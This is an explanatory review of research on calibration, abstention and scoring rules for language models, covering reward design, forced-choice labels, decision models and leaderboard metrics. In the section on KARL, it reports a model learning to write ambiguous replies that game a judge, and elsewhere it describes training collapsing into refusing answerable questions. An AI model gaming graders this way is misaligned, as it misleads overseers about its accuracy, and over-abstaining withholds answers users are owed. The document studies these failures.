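*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested more kinds of question on larger models. It has over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, such as one that asks how much of a drug to give a dog but omits the weight the dose depends on. It counts "I don't know", caveats and requests for clarification as abstentions.

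In one often-quoted result, reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were based on. This is weak evidence about the effect of rewards, because the two reasoning models tested had learned by imitating solutions that other models wrote. They may have copied a habit of always reaching an answer.

Successive versions of Tülu 3 provide a more relevant comparison, because its developers released the model after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during instruction tuning and preference training, then fell after RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues report consistent results for the 70-billion-parameter version. On questions with missing information, however, abstention fell most sharply during instruction tuning, before the model had received any reward.

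The models often still expressed doubt in their reasoning, but their final answers were definite. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge model detected more expressions of uncertainty when it was given the full reasoning as well as the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but don't abstain on the unsolvable ones. A user who sees only the final answer wouldn't know about the doubt, even though the prompt left the models room to express it.

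Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models. At least part of training's effect is therefore on the model's tendency to finish with an answer, rather than on its ability to notice a problem. Their explanation that the failures come from a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty seems too strong.

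### Changing nothing but the reward

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". In every run, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Only the score for "I don't know", r, varied.

By the same reasoning as for error penalties, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. If r were −1, abstentions would score the same as errors, as they do under binary grading.

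| Points for "I don't know" | Confidence threshold | Qwen: right / wrong / "I don't know" | Granite: right / wrong / "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

When the reward deducted half a point for "I don't know", neither model chose it after training. Always answering is the best policy under this reward, because a random pick from four options is right 25% of the time, so the chance of being right never falls low enough for "I don't know" to score better. Training with this reward reduced Qwen's use of "I don't know" from 7.3% to zero, even though the prompt told the models to answer only if they were certain.

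Qwen gave 12.6 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones per 100 questions in the harshest run than in the run that rewarded abstaining with 0.3 points. About 30% of these extra answers were right, little better than picking at random.

Since only the reward differed, it must have caused these changes in guessing, apart from random variation between training runs. The pattern is too large and regular to be chance, although each test had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are rough. Granite's results also show that models don't settle exactly at the threshold. When abstaining scored zero, Granite answered only 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right.

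The reward had no such effect on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite hardly ever replied "I don't know" to them before training, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. At r = −0.25, it finished with 66% right, 34% wrong and no abstentions. Changing the reward may therefore not increase abstention if the model never tries abstaining. Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by first training the model on examples of abstention.

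Their experiment measures guessing but doesn't ask the models how sure they are. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. It describes rewards that depend on the model's confidence, ranging from ones that favour underconfidence to ones that favour overconfidence. Models tended to shift in the direction the reward favoured. However, these rewards score confidence directly, unlike an ordinary correctness reward.

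### Reasoning models that judge themselves better

Other researchers have found that reasoning models are better calibrated. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model had to answer questions and then choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration.

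On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 72% of the time and had an ECE of 0.129. A reasoning model built on the same base had an ECE of 0.042 with almost the same accuracy, 73%, so better answers can't explain its lower ECE. The instruction-tuned model chose one of two confidence levels, centred on 85% and 95%, for more than 80% of the questions.

Yoon and colleagues traced the gain to the reasoning itself. When they removed detours from the reasoning, such as considering other answers and backtracking, the ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161. The ECE of an ordinary model, GLM-4, fell from 0.150 to 0.029 when its prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4 received no further training, so the improvement can't have come from a reward.

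These findings are compatible with the evidence of harm, because the studies measured confidence differently and compared different kinds of models. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed, and compared post-trained models with pretrained ones. Yoon and colleagues used the confidence that models stated, and compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones, which had already gone through post-training. A model can give the same answer every time and still state a confidence of only 65%.

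Kirichenko and colleagues measured whether models decline questions they shouldn't answer. Yoon and colleagues' prompt required both an answer and a confidence level, so models could express uncertainty through the confidence level instead of abstaining. Training could therefore make a model guess more often while reasoning makes its stated confidence in each guess more accurate. People who read only the answers would still be worse off, because more of those answers would be guesses.

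The improvement has limits. Even the reasoning models rarely put their confidence below 55%. The reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.195 on a harder set of questions, of which it answered 49% correctly. Making models reason for longer didn't reliably help.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that more reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at predicting how much confidence experts had expressed in scientific findings. On statements from the United Nations' climate panel, the model overestimated the experts' confidence by 6 percentage points without reasoning and by 21.3 points with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. This doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' result, because the model was judging how certain the science is, not whether its own answer was right. But it shows that reasoning can also increase confidence without justification.

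### How far this applies to larger models

The experiments that change the reward used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Tülu 3 extends the evidence on abstention to 70 billion parameters, but it compares training stages that also differed in data and algorithm. Outside researchers can't run either kind of test on the leading commercial models, because companies don't usually release the versions from before post-training.

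Researchers can still test finished models for overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models and found that all four were overconfident, since they answered too often when errors were heavily penalized. Overconfidence therefore isn't limited to small models, but this test can't separate the effect of rewards from habits the models learned in pretraining or instruction tuning.

The mechanism in the 60/40 example doesn't depend on a model's size. A larger model will answer more questions correctly, but where it can't do better than 60%, a correctness reward still favours giving the likelier answer every time. How strongly this affects a commercial model depends on what else its developers reward. Microsoft AI, for instance, penalises confident errors on factual questions more than abstentions. Even models from the same company can behave very differently, as OpenAI's o4-mini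 and GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA. The small-model experiments are good evidence of what happens when only correct answers are rewarded, but much weaker evidence about models trained on a mixture of rewards.

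## Do forced labels produce confident misclassification?

Companies often use language models to assign labels instead of answering questions. A model may mark a comment as toxic, sort a customer's request into one of 20 categories, or judge whether another model's summary is accurate. Its output is usually one item from a fixed list, so a program that acts on the label may get no sign that it was uncertain. People label training data in much the same way, so their doubts can also be lost before a model is trained on the data.

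### How a 55% majority becomes "toxic"

Suppose a platform asks 1,001 people whether a comment is toxic, and 551 of them (55%) say yes. The platform records only the majority's answer, "toxic", and trains a model on it with the same loss that developers use in pretraining. The model minimizes that loss by giving "toxic" a probability as close to 100% as it can. If the platform trains on the individual votes instead, the loss is lowest when the model gives "toxic" a probability of 55%. The raters had to answer yes or no in both cases, so the false certainty comes from discarding the 450 dissenting votes.

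Few platforms can afford 1,001 raters per comment. With three raters picked at random, a comment like this gets a "toxic" majority 57% of the time. The majority label varies from one such comment to the next, so a model trained on many of them would learn to give "toxic" a probability of about 57%. The share of "toxic" majorities rises to 84% with 101 raters and 99.9% with 1,001. Adding raters makes the majority label more reliable but hides more of their disagreement.

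Whether 99% is overconfident depends on what the label means. As a forecast of what the majority of a large group would say, 99% is reasonable and would pass a calibration test against majority labels, but it is 44 points too high as an estimate of the share of people who would find the comment toxic.

That difference can change the decision. Suppose leaving the comment up does one unit of harm for each reader who finds it toxic, and removing it does two units for each reader who doesn't. For every 100 readers, leaving it up does 55 units of harm and removing it does 90. A platform that believes the 99% figure would expect 99 units from leaving it up and 2 from removing it, so it would remove the comment.

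### When more than one label is reasonable

Keeping the individual votes doesn't preserve every kind of doubt. A rater may think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for a comment, perhaps because it could be a joke between friends or the instructions don't define toxicity. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare forced-choice ratings, in which a rater picks one label, with response-set ratings, in which a rater picks every label that could reasonably apply.

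A 55% vote for "toxic" can come from very different opinions. In one case, 55% of raters think only "toxic" is reasonable and 45% think only "not toxic" is. In another, 25% accept only "toxic", 15% accept only "not toxic", and 60% accept both and flip a coin, so 85% consider "toxic" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of forced-choice ratings can distinguish such cases unless the options cover every combination of labels a rater might find reasonable. Adding "maybe", with an instruction to choose it when both labels are reasonable, would cover the missing combination.

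Indeterminacy also affects which judge model developers choose, since they usually prefer the one that agrees most often with human raters. Suppose a person finds 30 of 100 comments clearly toxic, 40 clearly acceptable and 30 ambiguous, and labels the ambiguous ones "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge A sorts the comments into the same three groups but labels the ambiguous ones "not toxic" when forced to choose, so it agrees with the person on only 70 comments. Judge B labels the ambiguous comments "toxic" but also mislabels ten clearly acceptable comments as toxic. It agrees with the person on 90 comments, so the developers choose it.

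If the platform wants to remove everything that could reasonably count as toxic, A is the better judge. Its response sets lead to the right decision on all 100 comments, compared with 90 for B. But the platform has to ask A for every reasonable label. If it keeps asking for just one, it will leave up the 30 ambiguous comments.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for such mistakes by using nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The models resolved ambiguity very differently. When a judge gave a summary the negative label for fluency, the estimated chance that it would also accept the positive label ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

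Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight judges, forced-choice ratings ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first for toxicity and Mistral Small seventh. Mistral Small was the best under the response-set measure, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions. Guerdan and colleagues describe such reversals as common but not universal. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a forced-choice measure still picked the best judge.

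However, the datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets by assuming various rates at which people who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of rates from the judge models. The experiments therefore show that forced-choice ratings can lead developers to choose a much worse judge, but the loss could differ with real raters.

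Keeping the full split of human votes prevented much of the loss. A measure that compared the judge's answers with that split did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed rate reached about 20% to 30%. Above that, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items corrected most of the remaining error.

### Is an "unclear" label enough?

A label for unclear cases helps only if models use it. Xu (2026) tested this in *Cherry-pick Override* with AVeriTeC, a set of fact-checking claims, each with evidence and a verdict from human annotators. The annotators had marked 150 of the tested claims as having conflicting evidence. Judge models read each claim with its evidence and chose a verdict.

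When the options were "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "supported" or "refuted" for 84% of these 150 claims. A three-model panel, deciding by majority vote, did so for 88.7%. Adding "conflicting" as a fourth option reduced the panel's rate to 18.7%, or 28 claims. The missing label therefore caused most of the panel's errors on these claims.

The panel was very confident in many of the remaining errors. One was on the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%. Its confidence averaged 90% over all 28 errors, compared with 93% when it correctly chose "supported" or "refuted". Accepting only verdicts with at least 90% confidence would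 have stopped 12 of the 28 errors, but also cut the panel's accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 65%.

Majority voting caused some of these errors, just as it hid the 45% who didn't find the comment toxic. All three judges voted on 27 of the 28 claims. On 13 of those, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to pick a side.

Xu also tested four newer models separately, with two versions of the instructions. The detailed version described four situations that call for "conflicting", told the judge not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three worked examples. The neutral version listed the four labels and briefly explained each. The table shows how often each model chose "supported" or "refuted" for claims with conflicting evidence.

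| Judge | Detailed instructions | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |

With neutral instructions, all four models picked a side on about six in ten of these claims, even though the right label was on the list. Someone who just adds "unclear" to a list of labels will probably get results closer to those in the right-hand column.

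Detailed instructions also seem to lead judges to choose "conflicting" when the evidence is one-sided. Xu's descriptions of this effect contradict each other, but the likelier reading is that neutral instructions reduced such errors by 2 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. The effect matters because one-sided claims are far more common. AVeriTeC's development set has 427 claims that are supported or refuted and 38 with conflicting evidence. If the rates for GPT-5.6 Terra held there, the detailed instructions would prevent about 13 unjustified verdicts and add about 38 false "conflicting" labels. That could still be worthwhile for a fact-checker who sends every "conflicting" claim to a person.

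The models could often detect the conflict. Xu asked them in a new conversation whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 claims it had wrongly labeled as supported or refuted, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The other two models failed Xu's checks of whether the test was reliable for them. Having GPT-5.6 Terra list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict reduced its errors on conflicting claims from 29% to 18%, but increased its false "conflicting" labels from 9% to 20%.

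All these figures depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable for this category. In a trial review of 20 claims, two reviewers agreed on only ten labels. One thought three claims should keep a "conflicting" verdict and the other thought two should, but they chose none of the same claims. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be defensible. For example, someone could reasonably call the face mask claim "refuted" because it is about masks in general.

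### Models that can only choose

A decision model takes a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe AI announced its first decision model, Jev, on 15 September 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a community index that already tracks more than 170 of these models.

Because the probabilities for a list of options must add up to 100%, some option will get a high or middling probability even if none of them fits. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a design that gives each option a score z and converts the scores to probabilities with the formula

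pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ.

If three options score 4, 2 and 2, the best one gets a probability of 79%. If they score −4, −6 and −6, the best one also gets 79%, because only the differences between the scores matter. The probability therefore doesn't show whether the top option fits well or is just the best of a bad list. Antunes and colleagues add a separate score for how well each option fits on its own, and allow "none of these" as an option.

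In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) argues that Jev's answers make most sense if it suppresses a third value besides true and false. Estimating that value raised the match between Jev's probabilities and the correct ones from 0.771 to 0.978 on one measure. This suggests that the output leaves out useful information, but a better fit doesn't prove that the model represents "I don't know" internally. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's design, so it may work differently.

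A user can give a decision model a "none" option, but many models rarely choose it. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), researchers at the telephone software company Dialpad, tested nine decision models and 13 ordinary language models on eight contact-centre tasks. They report that choosing "none" too rarely was the largest source of error for most of the decision models. One task was to match a customer's request to one of 4 to 21 listed options. Of the 762 requests, 618 matched a listed option and 144 did not.

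| Model | Type | Right when an option fitted | Right when none fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 92.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna-Decisions | Decision model | 89.8% | 25.0% |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | Decision model | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Language model | 86.4% | 81.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 90.5% | 29.2% |

Jev correctly labelled 35 more of the requests that had a matching option than Qwen did, but 86 fewer of the requests that matched nothing. A company that tested only on requests with a matching option would have chosen Jev, which would be the wrong model if the company often received requests that matched nothing. Gemini-Decision-1's results show that a decision model can use the "none" option well, and Claude Haiku's show that a text-generating model can have the same weakness as Jev.

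In another task, models had to pick which of three help articles answered a customer's question, or reply that none did. When no article was relevant, Jev gave the correct reply 45% of the time, Qwen 77% and the language model GPT-5.6-Luna 28%.

Jev mislabeled about 113 of the 144 requests that matched nothing, but its confidence was 90% or higher on only 12 of those errors. A program that read the probability could have caught roughly nine in ten of the errors, while one that read only the label would have missed them all. The customer requests were synthetic, so the rates may be different for real customers.

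Jev's use of such an option varies with the task. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) reports that Jev's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 65.6% when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer to 2,382 clinical questions. Jev still recognised about two-thirds of the time that the answer was missing, far more often than with the contact-centre requests.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that Jev largely abstained where people did. Both rated whether a dialogue system could recover from its errors, with "N/A" as an option. Jev answered "N/A" for all seven dialogues that had two or more "N/A" ratings from people, seven of the eight that had one, and three of the ten that had none. Most of the people who answered "N/A" noted that the system had made no error. The absence of an error may be easier to recognise than a request that almost fits a category.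 Models can also choose an extra option too often, as Ling and colleagues found with logic problems.

### When a forced label is defensible

Some decisions have to be made without certainty. A platform must leave a comment up or take it down, and a contact centre has to send each call somewhere. A forced label is reasonable in such cases if the system also records a probability and sends doubtful cases to a person or a better model. The probability must also measure what the user thinks it measures. A 99% probability learned from majority votes would get the disputed comment removed without review, while 55% would send it for review.

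Jev's probabilities are often good enough for a confidence threshold to be useful. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev on 37 datasets, including moderation and the sorting of requests, and found its probabilities for listed options well calibrated. But *Commit or Abstain?* cites evidence that Jev's confidence can stay high when the text contains nothing relevant to the question, and a threshold wouldn't catch those cases.

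Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested the whole procedure by having the judge pick the better reply in each pair. They accepted Jev's verdict if its confidence was above a threshold fixed in advance, and otherwise used the verdict of GPT-6, which cost 277 times as much per judgment. They sent 31% of the 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

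The saving was smaller on harder material. On two new sets of questions where Jev was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the procedure sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy exactly. The procedure also works less well when a wrong reply is more elaborately written than the right one, because Jev's confidence then predicts its errors less reliably. Li and colleagues found that every language model they tested was close to chance but still confident when judging long passages of prose without a reference text. Sending doubtful cases to a stronger model doesn't help there, because the judges report too little doubt and the stronger model is no more accurate.

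## Can scoring reward admitted doubt without rewarding evasion?

If "I don't know" gets no credit, a model scores best by guessing, but if it gets too much, the model scores best by abstaining even on questions it could answer. A good scoring rule has to avoid both problems, and it shouldn't give credit for replies too vague to mark wrong. Developers can change the scoring in the tests they use to compare models or in the training rewards.

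### Stating the rule in the test

Kalai and colleagues recommend changing existing tests instead of adding new ones. Each question in an open-rubric test states how the grader will score errors and abstentions, so the model can guess on one test and abstain on another.

They tried this with the consistency check that had lowered the accuracy of four leading models. With this check, a model abstains if its two answers to a question don't agree. They scored the models on SimpleQA with and without the check, first with ordinary questions and then with the scoring rule added to each question. The table shows points per 100 questions before and after the check.

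| Model | Rule not stated, errors lose 0 | Rule not stated, errors lose 1 | Rule stated, errors lose 0 | Rule stated, errors lose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, and raises its score in the other three. It also helped at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, where all four models were overconfident enough to score below zero without it. A developer who compared models on open-rubric tests would therefore have a reason to adopt the check whatever the penalty.

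The gains in the third column are partly a result of the design. When the prompt said that only right answers counted, the researchers replaced the last step of the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The check could then no longer lower accuracy by adding abstentions. Adapting the check to a known scoring rule is fair, but it means the column doesn't show abstention and high accuracy occurring together.

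When each error lost a point, comparing GPT-5's answers helped it more than telling it the penalty. It scored 28 with the comparison alone and 18 with the stated penalty alone. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two changes helped about equally.

Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests are more realistic in one respect, because users rarely state a confidence threshold. A high score on an open-rubric test shows that a model can adjust to a stated penalty, but not that it can choose a sensible one itself. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator, and a model has to infer that difference from the question. Tests with a different unstated penalty for each question could measure this skill, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is.

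### Leaderboards that take points off

Some published scores already penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document that describes the model's test results. That score subtracts a point for each error, as does the net score on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites AA-Omniscience results from 2025, in which at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero, lower than if they had never answered.

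AA-Omniscience also has a "hallucination rate", which divides the number of wrong answers a model gives by the number of questions it didn't get right, including those on which it abstained, rather than by all its answers. If a model gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong and never abstains, its hallucination rate is 100%. If another gets 20 right and 40 wrong and abstains on 40, its rate is 50%, although it made four times as many errors.

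The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. On the SimpleQA results for OpenAI's two small models, the same formula gives o4-mini a rate of 97% and GPT-5-mini a rate of 25%. The rate is a poor guide to how often someone will receive a false answer, because that also depends on how much the model knows.

Artificial Analysis's main index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to a measure of avoiding false answers, which can produce odd incentives. Suppose the second measure is one minus the hallucination rate, and a model gets 50 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. Replacing one abstention with a right answer adds about 0.05 points to the index, while replacing it with a wrong answer subtracts 0.10. The model should therefore answer only if it is at least 67% likely to be right.

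The same formula can reward evasion when a model is more accurate. If the model gets 80 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 10, its hallucination rate is 10/20, or 50%. Replacing one abstention with a right answer raises the rate to 10/19, or 53%. The higher accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index, but the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.13, so the model scores better by abstaining on a question it could answer correctly. A net score doesn't have this problem, because a right answer always adds a point.

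A plain error penalty doesn't automatically favour the most cautious system either. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports a test of three products that search a set of documents before answering. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products. They asked 1,000 factual questions three times each and deducted four points for each error, without telling the products about the penalty.

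Google's product had the highest accuracy, at 96.8%, followed by OpenAI's at 94.8% and CustomGPT.ai's at 86.6%. With the penalty, OpenAI's product came first with 86 points per 100 questions, Google's had 79 and CustomGPT.ai's had 77. The scores also include a four-point penalty for answering any of 18 questions that the documents didn't cover, even if the answer was right. Without this rule, the scores would be about 87 for OpenAI's product, 85 for Google's and 78 for CustomGPT.ai's.

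Of the three products, CustomGPT.ai's abstained the most, on 11.1% of the questions, and still came last. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were abstentions on questions for which its search had found the answer. All three products were right on between 97% and 98% of the questions they answered, so by abstaining more, CustomGPT.ai's product missed many right answers and avoided few errors.

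### Paying for "I don't know" in training

The simplest change to training is a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, note that this sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, whatever the question is about.

In practice, training on this reward can produce a model that abstains far too often. One cause is the way GRPO, the common training algorithm, compares replies to the same question. It converts each reward *r* into an "advantage":

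advantage = (*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives eight replies to a hard question, of which seven are wrong and one is an abstention. The average reward is −7/8, or −0.875, and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The advantages are

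- abstention: (0 + 0.875)/0.33 ≈ 2.65
- each wrong answer: (−1 + 0.875)/0.33 ≈ −0.38.

Abstaining was the best of the eight replies, so it is reasonable to make it more likely for this question. But the formula doesn't account for how small the penalty is. If a wrong answer lost 0.1 points instead of 1, the average and standard deviation would both shrink tenfold, and the advantages would be the same.

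Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call the result an "abstention trap". They sampled eight replies per factual question from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Among the groups of eight that could affect how often a model abstains, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Early training therefore mostly teaches the model to abstain, and because the same parameters handle every question, it also starts abstaining on questions it could answer. Once all eight replies are abstentions, every reward and advantage is 0, so the model stops learning. Llama 3.1 8B quickly reached 100% abstention in the run that updated the model after every 64 questions.

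The trap isn't inevitable. Pan and colleagues trained models of similar size with the same three-valued reward for 20 steps, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, still averaged 67% accuracy on the answerable questions in AbstentionBench. The reward's effects evidently depend on the training questions and settings. In Jha and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, Granite's results fell in between.

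### How hard questions silence easy ones

Che and colleagues give a mathematical account of the collapse. Suppose a model first decides whether to answer. It answers with probability *a*, and *v* is the log-odds of answering, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). An error loses *L* points, and *q* is the chance that an answer would be right. Developers usually also penalise a model for moving away from its starting version, which had log-odds *v*₀, and *β* is the strength of that penalty. For one question, training changes *v* in proportion to

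*a*(1 − *a*) × [(1 + *L*)*q* − *L* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)].

The first part of the bracket is the expected score from answering. The last part, the penalty for having changed, pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both parts. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore receives almost no push to start again from either part, even though developers might expect the penalty to prevent such a collapse.

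Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in half of a test and a 20% chance in the other half. A right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5, and abstaining scores zero. Over 100 questions, a model that answers everything can expect 55 right answers and 45 errors, for a score of −147.5. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, for an expected 22.5 points. But abstaining on everything is such a large improvement over answering everything that training can carry the model past the best policy to complete abstention. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that curve will think training is going well.

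The collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average and the decision to answer one question affects the decisions on others. If the model had an independently trained setting for each question, it would learn to answer the easy ones and abstain on the rest.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, by making the first token of each reply a choice between answering and refusing. They tracked 500 questions that the model could usually answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1%. The model hadn't lost the knowledge, because it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when made to answer. When they repeated the run without the reward signal from the hard questions but changed nothing else, the median stayed at 100%, so the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones.

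A version with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000. This was only one run, and the researchers built the training set so that answering everything would lose points. They didn't test refusals written in ordinary sentences, where the model doesn't decide whether to answer at a fixed point.

GRPO can also cause the opposite error when answers are rare. If seven replies abstain and one answers, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty is. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 9 points is meant to favour answering only when that chance is above 90%, so the model would be trained to answer many questions on which it should abstain.

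### Rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other replies in a group of eight. If none of the eight is right, an abstention earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1. If at least one is right, right answers earn 1 point, while abstentions and wrong answers both lose 1. In the first stage of training, replies to half the questions are instead scored only on correctness, so errors and abstentions get the same score and the reward can't favour abstaining.

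The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, after different kinds of training. The last three columns show those results with error penalties applied.

| Reward used in training | Right / wrong / abstained | No penalty | Errors lose 1 | Errors lose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 38.7 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Correctness only | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0% | 56.3 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
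| Three-valued | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 34.9 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 42.7 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL gives more right answers than the three-valued reward, but also more wrong ones. It scores best of the four if each wrong answer loses between about 0.5 and 1.5 points. The correctness reward scores better than KARL when the penalty is smaller, and the three-valued reward does when it is larger.

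KARL did less well by this standard with Qwen2.5-7B. It got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% for the model trained with the three-valued reward. Only about 43% of KARL's extra answers were right, so the three-valued model did better under the scoring rule it was trained on. Gao and colleagues still rate KARL far higher, at 51.3 to 26.0, because their combined score penalizes abstaining too often.

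KARL's reward explains why it answers so often. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right and the other seven replies all attempt an answer. An eighth attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average. An abstention earns a point if the other seven are all wrong and loses one otherwise, so it averages 2(1 − *p*)⁷ − 1. Answering earns more when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)⁷, which happens when *p* is above about 20%. The method therefore favors answering many questions that the model will usually get wrong.

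The training questions also matter. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, abstention was hardly ever rewarded. Llama then abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

They also found a kind of evasion that no choice of reward values would prevent. When a judge model sorted replies into right, wrong and abstaining, the model being trained learned to write ambiguous replies. The judge could mark such a reply as right if it contained the right answer and as abstaining if it didn't, so the model could earn points for right answers without losing any for wrong ones.

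Gao and colleagues stopped this by first searching each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" and counting any match as an abstention. One reply gave a general description of a library database, followed by a statement that the model didn't know its specific type. The search counts this reply as an abstention. But like Moon's phrase-matching program, it can also deny credit to a right answer with an honest caveat.

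### Scoring a confidence figure

Another approach makes the model answer every question but also state its confidence, and rewards both. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines correctness with the Brier score. For a stated confidence *c*, the reward is

- right answer: 1 − (1 − *c*)²
- wrong answer: −*c*².

At 60% confidence, a right answer earns 0.84 points and a wrong one loses 0.36. If the model's real chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is highest when it states exactly *p*, and is then

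*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. A reward for correctness alone gives the model no incentive to report its confidence accurately, because stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

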